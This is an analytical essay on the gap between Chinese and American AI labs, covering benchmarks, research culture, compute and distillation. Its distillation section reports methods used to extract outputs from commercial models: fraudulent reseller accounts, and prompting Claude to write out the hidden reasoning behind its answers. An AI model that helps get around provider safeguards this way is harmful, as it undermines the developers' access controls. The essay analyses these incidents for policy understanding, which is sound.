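A leaderboard can measure progress only on a task that somebody has already defined. When the moderator at the summit asked about the next paradigm, Yao said that it had been easy to imagine success for a reasoning model, because its score in mathematics might rise from 10 to 80. It is harder to say what would convince people that a model had learned to teach itself. The model might have to make money by trading or solve a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve, and researchers have not agreed on a test.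 A team could therefore make progress on continual learning for two years without improving any score that its manager has to report.

Yao said in June that benchmarks are still useful but that labs easily overfit to them, meaning they train a model to do well on a particular kind of question without making it better at others. Benchmark questions are usually long and precise, whereas users type a vague sentence or two and then ask follow-up questions. Tencent released a preview of Hunyuan 3 partly to find faults that the leaderboards had missed. In *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*, Zheng and Liao also report that Yao complained about the Chinese industry's focus on rankings.

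American companies chase rankings too. In April 2025 Meta entered the Arena ranking with a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which was different from the model it released. In CAISI's tests, a small OpenAI model's score dropped about as much as DeepSeek's from public to private software tasks. The habit may be more common among labs that are behind, whatever their country. As Zhang pointed out, the leading American labs learn a great deal from their many users, while people rarely give Chinese models their most important work. A lab with less of this feedback has to rely more on tests.

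### Chinese labs that took risks

Several Chinese projects seem to contradict Yao. To judge them, it helps to ask whether anyone had already shown the goal was achievable and whether the lab's method was new.

| Project | What others had already shown | What the Chinese lab added | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's latent attention | A model can work with a smaller cache, at some cost in quality | A compressed cache with no loss of quality in DeepSeek's tests | New method for a known goal |
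| DeepSeek's R1 | Long reasoning improves answers | Reasoning learned without human examples | New method for a known goal |
| Moonshot's use of Muon | The optimiser works on small models | Stable training with a trillion parameters | Improvement |
| Moonshot's Kimi Linear | Cheaper forms of attention are faster but usually weaker | Better results than full attention on long tasks | Improvement, possibly a major one |
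| DeepSeek-OCR | A model can read text in an image | Images as a compact way to store long texts | Close to a new direction |
| DeepSeek's work on continual learning | No method that works well | No working method yet | Unproven goal |

DeepSeek's latent attention is good evidence against the broadest form of the claim that Chinese labs' research culture discourages new directions, because most companies would have considered it too risky. DeepSeek-OCR, from October 2025, turns pages of text into images and feeds them to the model. It could recover about 97 per cent of the text when the image used a tenth as many tokens as the text. Other researchers had trained language models on pictures of text before, but hardly anyone had thought of images as a way to compress it.

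Lab Index also credits DeepSeek with directions that large companies and other start-ups would not try, including a series of models that write formal proofs. But Google DeepMind and Zhang's team at ByteDance were doing the same kind of work.

The best counterexample may be continual learning, which Yao had used as an example of a problem that people in China avoid. Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek wanted to solve it before building more general intelligence, because a model that could keep learning would speed up the company's own research. According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), he said that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not made any of them work. But the topic is fashionable. Yao said in January that people were discussing self-learning models in every café in Silicon Valley, so Liang's choice is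 better evidence that he tolerates failure than that he has found a direction nobody else has noticed.

Zhipu took an earlier risk. Tang Jie told the summit that in 2019 his laboratory was doing well internationally in graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, but stopped work on both to focus on large models. OpenAI released GPT-2 that year but did not release ChatGPT until 2022.

Yao's claim is therefore too broad. Some Chinese labs readily try unproven methods when the goal is clear, such as a smaller cache or better reasoning. Their work toward goals that nobody has reached has produced much less. Most of the examples come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which fits his remark that labs in the same country differ widely.

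### How scarcity can look like caution

Suppose two labs are equally willing to take risks, but one can afford two large bets on new ideas each year and the other can afford 20. Each bet has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that a lab has at least one success from n bets is

P = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

| | 2 bets a year | 20 bets a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one success in a year | 19% | 88% |
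| Average number of successes in a year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of no success in three years | 53% | 0.2% |

More than half of the labs that make two bets a year will have no successes after three years. An outsider would probably call them timid, although they are as bold as the larger lab. Better judgement could help, but a lab making only two bets would have to choose ideas that each had a 65 per cent chance of success to have an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

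So far the smaller lab has only been unlucky, and that is no reason to stop betting if it cares only about its average result. Suppose a safe project is worth 1 and a successful bet is worth 15. With a one-in-ten chance of success, a bet is worth 1.5 on average, so the lab should choose bets over safe projects whether it can run two or 20.

The smaller lab should instead choose safe projects if it has to produce something every year to keep its investors or customers, even though those projects are worth less on average. If it spends everything on risky projects, it has an 81 per cent chance of ending the year with nothing, compared with 12 per cent for the larger lab. DeepSeek had no outside investors for its first three years, so Liang could accept failures that might have ruined a start-up with as few chips and less patient backers.

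A lab that is behind also has better low-risk projects available. It can reproduce what the leaders have just done and will very probably succeed, while the leaders have nobody to copy. Some of the boldness of American labs may come from being ahead.

Liang told investors that free research needs very few chips and nobody working on it full-time, only many people thinking about the problem. His remark is a reason to doubt that a shortage of chips explains everything, and Yao's career partly supports him. In 2022, as a doctoral student at Princeton, Yao connected one of Google's language models to Wikipedia and got it to answer a question by looking things up over several steps. This work led to ReAct, an influential method for building agents, and did not require him to train a large model. A chip shortage is therefore a poor explanation when researchers never try an idea on a small model,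 though it can explain well why a lab is unable to test a promising idea at scale.

China also has many labs. Ten labs that each make two different bets a year together have the same 88 per cent chance of at least one success as a single lab that makes 20. But that chance falls if they all reproduce the same American result. Liang complained to investors that China has far too many companies building foundation models and that they all do the same thing, while the United States has perhaps three. If he is right, China loses more new ideas because its labs imitate than because its chips are divided among many labs.

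How much of the caution is real can't be determined from the historical record. Since Chinese labs began serious work on large models in 2023, the clearest new paradigm has been reasoning models, which OpenAI developed first. If American labs had ten times the compute at the time, and every unit of compute was equally likely to produce the discovery, they had a 91 per cent chance of making it first. An American lab would therefore be expected to succeed first even if Chinese researchers were just as adventurous.

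### Other possible causes

Some of the lab leaders Lambert met blamed education. Yet DeepSeek did its most original work with a team trained largely in China, and Yao was an undergraduate at Tsinghua before he went to Princeton. If Chinese schooling makes researchers cautious, those who move to American labs should choose safer projects than their colleagues do. Nobody seems to have checked this, and the comparison would be imperfect because people who emigrate may be bolder than those who stay. Lin and Tang both said at the summit that younger Chinese researchers are more willing to take risks. If so, the labs should become more adventurous as these researchers start to run them.

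Lin thought investors were part of the problem. He said rich Americans had put money into early electric cars despite leaking roofs and fatal accidents, and he did not believe rich people in China would have done so. Investors there have also had trouble selling their stakes, and an investor who can't sell will want the company to earn money early. Analyse Asia's *The Real Reason Chinese AI Startups Are Going Global with Jing Yang* reports that HongShan, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital, had invested only a quarter of the $9 billion fund it raised in 2022, partly because opportunities to sell had collapsed.

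In 2026, Zhipu and MiniMax went public and DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, which offers a test of this explanation. If cautious investors were the main obstacle, these companies should now start more long and uncertain projects. They may not, because public shareholders can be impatient too.

Commercial work could keep researchers from trying new directions even at a lab with plenty of chips. Tang said that delivery work had kept talented researchers such as Lin from more creative projects, and suggested that the government could help free their time. Zhang's team had the same problem after its silver medal. If commercial work is the main cause, managers will use extra chips to serve more customers, and research will stay as cautious as before.

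Lin also described a setback that neither chips nor customers caused. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, because they needed that long to bring out a chip. He replied that he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Neither side understood the other's work, and they missed the chance to design a model and a chip together. Transformers were still standard three years later, and Lin regrets not pushing harder.

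Yao's explanation, that Chinese labs started later, does not fit the differences between them very well. Zhipu has worked on large models since 2019, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were founded in 2023 but have produced most of the original methods. But Moonshot's founder had already researched language models in the United States, so a company's age is only a rough guide to its researchers' experience. Government priorities may also matter. Brookings argues that Beijing's policies, along with constraints on the industry, push Chinese developers towards kinds of progress other than building the most capable model.

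Universities could help separate these causes because they have no customers to serve. Tang said that a few years ago a large company might have had 10,000 GPUs and a university one or none, but the difference may now be only tenfold. If lack of chips was the main obstacle, Chinese academics should soon be trying more new directions. If they mostly produce small improvements to existing models, a more likely cause would be education or the way universities judge research.

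A lab could run a better test itself by giving some randomly chosen teams extra chips, relieving others of benchmark targets and customer work for a year, and leaving the rest as they are. It would also need to record every project the teams proposed, including those that managers rejected and those that failed. If the teams with extra chips still chose safe problems and the teams without targets did not, the lab would know that its management was making its researchers cautious.

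## Learning from American models and from each other

Chinese labs may also get close to the frontier with few chips because other people have already done much of the research. A lab can train its model on an American model's answers, or it can read how a competitor solved a problem and do the same. A lab needs good engineers to do either, but it doesn't need a frontier lab's compute or an unusual culture.

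### What distillation transfers

In distillation, developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. They send the teacher many prompts, discard the bad answers and train the student to predict the remaining ones token by token. The training algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives to that token. Pretraining uses nearly the same formula on ordinary text, but a teacher can supply text on exactly the problems the developers care about.

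A developer who has the teacher model's weights can also train a student model to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contain more information than the one token it chose. American companies mostly sell only the finished text and hide the reasoning behind it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around the hidden reasoning by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. A student trained on such text learns a way of working through problems as well as the answers.

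Anthropic reports that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric. These grades provide a reward for reinforcement learning on tasks that no simple program can judge, such as writing a legal opinion. Other labs collected examples of Claude writing code and using tools. A model trained on these examples can learn when to open a file or run a test.

A good teacher model saves a lot of compute. If a lab wants a million correct solutions to hard problems and its own model solves one in 50, it has to generate 50 million attempts. A teacher that solves half of them needs only two million attempts, which run on someone else's chips. The lab also avoids many of the experiments that the teacher's developers needed to find a training method that worked.

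DeepSeek measured the benefit in its R1 paper, using its own model as the teacher. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to 47 per cent on a mathematics competition. Training the same model on R1's answers instead raised it to 73 per cent with much less compute. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for this training, but much smaller sets can also be useful. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages.

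Distillation can't replace pretraining, because it supplies far too little text. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese labs. If each answer had 5,000 tokens, which is probably too high, the total would be 80 billion tokens, or 0.25 per cent of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. A model trained on such answers therefore has to learn most of its facts elsewhere. The answers also don't show a lab how to keep thousands of chips busy or design a form of attention that needs less compute.

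Imitation also works less well on long tasks. Suppose a teacher model gets 99.5 per cent of steps right and its student 98 per cent, and one wrong step ruins the task. On a 10-step task, the teacher succeeds 95 per cent of the time and the student 82 per cent. On a 100-step task, they succeed 61 and 13 per cent of the time. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, but a student that has seen only a good teacher's work gets little practice at recovering. The lab has to let the student make its own mistakes in reinforcement learning, which takes compute.

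### What American companies and agencies have found

Anthropic published its account in February 2026. It does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, payment details and other records, and traced some of these to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

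OpenAI and Google disclosed similar activity in the same month, according to Just Security, a law and security policy website. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to get around its access restrictions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all compete with the Chinese labs, and Anthropic also campaigns for export controls. The three companies have not published the underlying records, but they are unlikely to have all misread their own traffic in the same way.

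On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models since late 2024, and wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as CyberScoop quotes them. The six include StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, but not ByteDance or Tencent.

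The table combines Anthropic's counts with the agencies' allegations, as described in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as of February 2026 | Teachers, according to the agencies | Skills the company wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Claude, Gemini | Programming, tool use |
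| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Claude, GPT, Gemini | Software engineering, mathematics |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Written reasoning, legal work, agent tasks |
| Alibaba | No figure | Claude, GPT-5 | Customer service, agent tasks |
| StepFun | No figure | Claude, GPT-5 | Programming, agent tasks |
| Zhipu | No figure | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Written reasoning |

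DeepSeek, whose methods other labs have adopted most often, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted. Claude's answers are therefore very unlikely to have been the main source of DeepSeek's progress, though Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected, and DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It does leave out data, but most of the models they list as DeepSeek's teachers came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 (December 2024) or R1 (January 2025), though they could have contributed to later updates. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 came later. Of the listed models, only versions of GPT-4 were available early enough to have helped with the original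 releases.

Buying answers is also cheap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price is $15 per million output tokens. At that price, and assuming 5,000 tokens per answer, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $11,000 and MiniMax's 13 million about $1 million. MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in nine months of 2025. The agencies' complaint makes more sense if "cost" includes what American companies spent on developing the models being distilled, which a distiller doesn't have to pay.

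The News International reports that by September Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. That is 12 times the February total, although the two totals cover different groups of companies.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They had received classified briefings and consulted American AI developers but also drew on the September advisory, so their conclusion is only partly independent of it.

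US officials and people close to the labs disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer. If distillation is the main reason, the US government can attribute the labs' success to theft and stay confident in export controls. People close to the labs would rather credit the labs' own work.

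### The Chinese replies

At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and legal. American labs use it to make small models from their own large ones, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

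*Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that after the advisory, China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's scientific and technological self-reliance. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

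DeepSeek had given a more specific reply in 2025, during *Nature*'s peer review of the R1 paper. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages containing many answers those models had generated. Any lab that trains on the recent web distils American models a little, even unintentionally.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told the company's Seed research team in August 2026 not to improve its models by distilling rival systems, even if that meant giving up some short-term gains. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, he thought distillation interfered with real long-term breakthroughs and mainly helped with leaderboard rankings. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers had similarly warned in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could stifle original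 work and leave developers waiting for other people's advances.

Zhang Yiming may have had other reasons too. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or trade blacklists over distillation, and ByteDance has large businesses abroad. The account comes from unnamed employees who spoke to The Paper, a state-backed Chinese outlet. It doesn't establish what Seed did before the meeting or has done since, though the instruction suggests that some people at Seed had been tempted.

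### What the labs publish

Chinese labs also learn from one another, mostly in the open. Chan, the Brookings researcher, told Congress that Zhipu had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, just as Moonshot had adopted DeepSeek's latent attention. Researchers who change employers, as several at DeepSeek have, take with them knowledge that never appears in papers.

A published method saves other labs many experiments. Testing one method on a 30-billion-parameter model takes an estimated 3,100 H200 chip-days, so a lab that has to try ten methods to find one that works uses 31,000 chip-days. A second lab that reads about the successful method can check it with 3,100, or skip the test if it trusts the first lab. But labs seldom publish their failures, so a lab looking for something new will probably repeat tests that others have already run.

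Open weights help even more than papers. With the weights, another lab can measure exactly how a model behaves, continue its training, or distil it using the full token probabilities, which American companies don't sell for their own models. DeepSeek's licence for R1 explicitly allows people to train other models on its answers.

If the five largest Chinese developers shared everything they learned, they would in some ways resemble a single lab with 650,000 B300-equivalents, about half the average for a large American developer. This is an upper limit, because each lab must still serve its own customers and train its own large models. Even so, a small lab such as DeepSeek benefits from many more experiments than its own chips can run.

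American researchers can read the same papers, and Chinese labs use American ideas just as freely, from the transformer to the Muon optimiser. Who publishes matters for the gap between the countries, because American labs can use everything DeepSeek and Moonshot publish while keeping many of their own latest methods secret. Publication helps explain how Chinese labs do so much with little compute, but by itself it should therefore help American labs at least as much.

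This exchange may become less open. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, which also affects other Chinese labs. The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could give American researchers less to study without reducing sharing within China.

### How much of the small lag distillation could explain

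The US government argues that distillation helped Chinese labs catch up, but their lag in April 2026 was about eight months, no shorter than the average since 2023. The agencies date the campaigns from late 2024, so a large effect should have shortened the lag in the following year. Distillation may instead have kept the lag from growing, since the frontier began to advance faster at about the time the campaigns started and American labs were buying far more chips.

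The News International reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek's own researchers thought their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to American models for distillation. On that estimate, access to American models shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months, which is a lot relative to its current lag, but DeepSeek would still be only nine months behind without it. The article gives no source for the estimate, and labs that distil more than DeepSeek could lose more.

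The strengths and weaknesses of Chinese models only partly match what distillation would produce. A model trained on another model's outputs should come closest to it on short problems with clear answers, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly level with Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics and science. It should do worse on rare facts and long tasks, as Chinese models generally do. But a shortage of compute would produce much the same pattern, because pretraining and practice on long tasks both need many chips. All three labs in Anthropic's account wanted Claude's skill as an agent, yet Chinese models still trail clearly in agent tasks. Either this skill is hard to copy, or the labs would have been even further behind without Claude.

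Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If the resemblance were only superficial, Chinese models' scores should fall more than those of comparable American models when testers switch to private questions. In CAISI's software tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score did not fall more than GPT-5.4 mini's. This is weaker evidence of a real match than it seems, because OpenAI may have distilled GPT-5.4 mini from a larger model.

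One result is hard to attribute to direct copying. According to the House committees, an American developer found in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu could not simply have bought Mythos Preview's answers through a reseller, as it could with models on public sale, so its model must have gained the skill from the outputs of weaker models, from Zhipu's own training methods, or from both.

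Overall, the evidence suggests that distillation accounts for a few months of Chinese labs' progress, mainly in post-training. Their position would be hard to explain without it, but distillation alone doesn't easily explain it either, because a lab needs a strong pretrained model before a teacher model's answers are much use.

### What the new restrictions should reveal

Anthropic made distillation much harder in October 2026. It stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract reasoning, prevented older models from reading newer models' reasoning, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. According to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic said these measures meant distillers could extract 90 to 99 per cent less reasoning. In September, the three agencies had advised American companies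 to give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. A lab that unknowingly trains on such answers could end up with a worse model than if it had been blocked.

The labs can look for other models to distil from. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot did so after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. If Google and Meta don't adopt similar defences, the restrictions will show only how losing their preferred teacher models affects the labs.

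Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026. The News International attributes the delay so far to the blocks on distillation and reports that the new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027. Zhipu's managers still expect to release it in December, only about a month late.

The two causes will be hard to separate because the US government and American labs are tightening access at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports. The type of weakness a lab shows may help distinguish them. A lab that has lost access to the models it learns from should fall behind mostly in reasoning and agent tasks, while one that has lost compute should also build smaller models with less knowledge and release them less often. Labs still have the answers they collected before October, so much of the effect may not show in models released in early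 2027.

How the lag changes over the following year will be more informative than the first jump. If it rises to nine months and stays there, Chinese labs can keep pace without American models, and distillation was only helping them release each model sooner. If they instead advance at 80 per cent of the American pace, the lag will grow by another 2.4 months every year. ByteDance's Seed can serve as a check, because losing access to Claude's reasoning should barely affect its models if it has followed Zhang Yiming's instruction.

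## Comparing labs with different compute and different cultures

A lab can be a few months behind the frontier because it lacks chips, because its managers avoid risk, or because it waits to learn from other labs' models. No two labs differ in only one of these ways, so comparing labs can't cleanly separate the causes. But some labs differ greatly in compute while sharing a country, a labour market and published methods, and at least one has changed chips while keeping most of its staff.

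### ByteDance Seed and DeepSeek

ByteDance Seed and DeepSeek face the same export controls, recruit from the same universities and read the same papers. Pilz and Khan project that Seed will have ten times as much compute as DeepSeek at the end of 2026.

| | ByteDance Seed | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Projected compute, end of 2026 | 350,000 B300-equivalents | 35,000 B300-equivalents |
| Main models | Language models behind Doubao; Seedance 2.5 for video | V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash |
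| Largest language model | Reportedly up to 10 trillion parameters, still in training | 1.6 trillion parameters (V4-Pro) |
| Open weights | Some models, such as the Seed-OSS series | All its main models |
| Well-known published methods | MegaScale, hyper-connections, DAPO | Latent attention, group relative policy optimisation, R1's training method |

Seed's published work is good. Using MegaScale, a training system from 2024, ByteDance's engineers ran 12,288 chips at 55 per cent of their peak speed, which is high for a cluster of that size. Seed also introduced hyper-connections, the multi-stream design that DeepSeek later had to stabilise. DAPO, which Seed published with Tsinghua University in March 2025, modifies DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning had brought a Qwen model to 47 per cent on a mathematics competition, and DAPO brought the same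 model to 50 per cent in half as many training steps.

DeepSeek still has the stronger record, because other labs have built more of its methods into their main models. Huxiu reports that Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group all use latent attention. Seed doesn't have a clear lead in capability either. In early December, MiniMax, a much smaller company than ByteDance, had the best Chinese score on Artificial Analysis's index. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance used compute inefficiently to build Doubao Pro.

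Reasoning models offer a closer comparison, since both labs had seen OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Zhang Chi, the former Seed researcher, told Into Asia that by December Seed believed it had caught up with GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, the next month. When Zhang joined Seed in early 2025, the whole department was trying to follow DeepSeek with a reasoning model of its own, although Seed was the richer lab.

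There are several objections to attributing this to culture. ByteDance has far more people to serve, with about 100 million daily users on Doubao alone. If Seed spent 80 per cent of its compute on serving and video, and DeepSeek spent 30 per cent on serving, Seed would have 70,000 B300-equivalents left for language research and DeepSeek 24,500. Seed's tenfold advantage would shrink to less than threefold. The 80 per cent is hypothetical, but ByteDance does make some of the best-known video models in China, which a comparison of language models leaves out.

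Seed also keeps its best language models closed, so it may have methods as good as DeepSeek's that no outsider has seen.

The compute figures are projections for the end of 2026, but the models were released earlier. Naslovi.net, a Serbian news site, reported in July that Liang Wenfeng had said DeepSeek had the equivalent of only 20,000 H100s, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is about 8,000 B300-equivalents, less than a quarter of the year-end projection. If so, DeepSeek probably had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents when it trained V4-Pro, which was released in April. That would have been enough, since 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed could do the pretraining in about four weeks. If Seed already had half of its year-end total by then, it had more than 40 times as much compute as DeepSeek. Correcting for the dates therefore makes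 DeepSeek's results more impressive, unless Seed also got most of its chips late in the year.

The objections about serving and video are good reasons not to infer much from Seed's benchmark scores. They do less to explain why DeepSeek was first with R1's method, because early trials of such a method need few chips, which Seed could easily have spared. But Seed and DeepSeek also differ in age, size, leadership and recruitment, so the comparison can't identify which part of DeepSeek's culture helped.

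### Meta's Llama 4

Meta is a simpler test of whether plenty of compute is enough for good research, because no government limited its supply of chips. Its CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, planned to end 2024 with computing power equal to nearly 600,000 H100s, or about 240,000 B300-equivalents. That is seven times what DeepSeek will probably have at the end of 2026. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came close to the best closed models. Nine months later, Meta had more chips but fell behind with Llama 4.

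Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. Maverick is poor evidence that Meta wasted compute. Meta trained it in about 2.4 million H100-hours, slightly fewer than the 2.8 million H800-hours that DeepSeek used for V3, and described it as comparable to V3 in reasoning and programming. But Meta had no model to match R1, although DeepSeek had published R1's method in January 2025.

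Meta tried to use its advantage in compute on Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, some 16 times as many as V3's pretraining. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning Behemoth for a closed model.

Accounts of what went wrong come mostly from outsiders and former staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta's engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify releasing it. In July 2025, SemiAnalysis blamed several technical decisions. It said Meta had split long texts into chunks in a way that made it harder for the model to reason across the boundaries, and had changed both its data source and its method of assigning tokens to experts partway through training. SemiAnalysis also thought that nobody with enough authority had chosen between competing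 research directions, which fits the rumour Nathan Lambert repeated about conflict over credit in the Llama group.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had used different versions of the model for different benchmarks to get better results, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in the people involved. LeCun had left to start his own company and had long disagreed with Meta's emphasis on language models, so he isn't a neutral witness. SemiAnalysis was also explaining a failure that was already well known. If Behemoth had succeeded, the same changes partway through might have looked like flexibility.

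Meta had the same founder and source of money when it built Llama 3 and Llama 4, but it had more compute for Llama 4. The task also changed, because the field was moving from larger pretrained models to reasoning. Even so, Meta's decline is hard to explain by a lack of chips. It is weaker evidence about Chinese labs, because good decisions may not make up for a shortage of compute even if bad decisions can make a lab with plenty of it fail. The leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all have a lot of compute.

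### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

In 2025 DeepSeek tried to change chips while keeping its founder, most of its researchers and its way of working. According to a Financial Times report summarised in insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out, and it then ran into persistent technical problems while training its next model, R2. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run.

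SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up's latest model with Huawei's Ascend chips* lists three reported causes: unstable chips, slower chip-to-chip links and weaker software than Nvidia's. These problems are especially serious for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends heavy traffic between chips. They were the main reason DeepSeek missed a planned launch in May. The company went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving.

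DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek had designed it partly for serving on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek probably still trained it on Nvidia's. In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* examined the published weights of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. A model's weights start as random numbers that software generates on the chips, and traces of those numbers survive in the finished model. The investigators searched for hardware and settings that would reproduce the traces. For V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, they found a match with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and confirmed it on a real one. Earlier DeepSeek models matched the older Hopper generation.

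This shows what hardware created the starting values, and a lab could in principle do that on one chip and train on others. But it would have little reason to, and using scarce Blackwell chips only for the quickest step would be odd. If DeepSeek did train V4 on them, better American chips got it past the problem that its own engineers and Huawei's had failed to solve in 2025. That favours the compute explanation, because the culture was much the same throughout. The chips seem to have mainly affected timing, though the missed launch makes it impossible to know how good R2 would have been.

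Huawei's chips still help DeepSeek, since every chip that serves users frees another for research. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* explains that Nvidia's advantage is larger in training than in serving. It estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could process about 24 trillion tokens a day with V4-Flash, or 6.9 trillion with V4-Pro, counting both prompts and answers. Liang reportedly thought that training a model the size of the world's largest would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series.

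MiniMax has reported a result much closer to parity. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, gives the company's figure of 1,589 tokens a second per chip, level with rival models on Nvidia's GB300. But this compares different models as well as different chips. M4 may need less computation per token, and it moves its KV cache to ordinary storage drives to save memory. To compare the chips, MiniMax would have to run M4 on both.

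Other labs may have more success training on Chinese chips than DeepSeek did in 2025. Zhang said that no Seed team that cared about speed trained on these chips, because they were so hard to use fully. In December 2026, Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* reported that Seed had finished pretraining its Seed-OSS models on them. The obstacle therefore seems to have been immature software, which engineers can improve, as well as the chips.

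### The estimate by Azhar and Petrovic

Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics labs, including DeepSeek and ByteDance, on the same trip as Lambert. In their May 2026 article, which Huxiu published in translation, they concluded that Chinese labs get four to seven times as much capability from each unit of compute as scaling laws predict.

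According to Azhar and Petrovic, the United States had three times as much AI compute as China in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much compute as American labs had two years earlier. Azhar and Petrovic assume that half of this compute served users, which leaves Chinese labs with about as much for training as American labs had in mid-2023. If capability depended only on compute, Chinese models would be 24 to 30 months behind. They put the actual lag at six to eight months.

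Their range can be reconstructed from these figures. If American compute grew eightfold in two years, it grew by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, each year. The efficiency advantage M is then the amount by which American compute grew between the date Chinese labs match in compute and the date they match in capability:

M = 2.8^(T − t)

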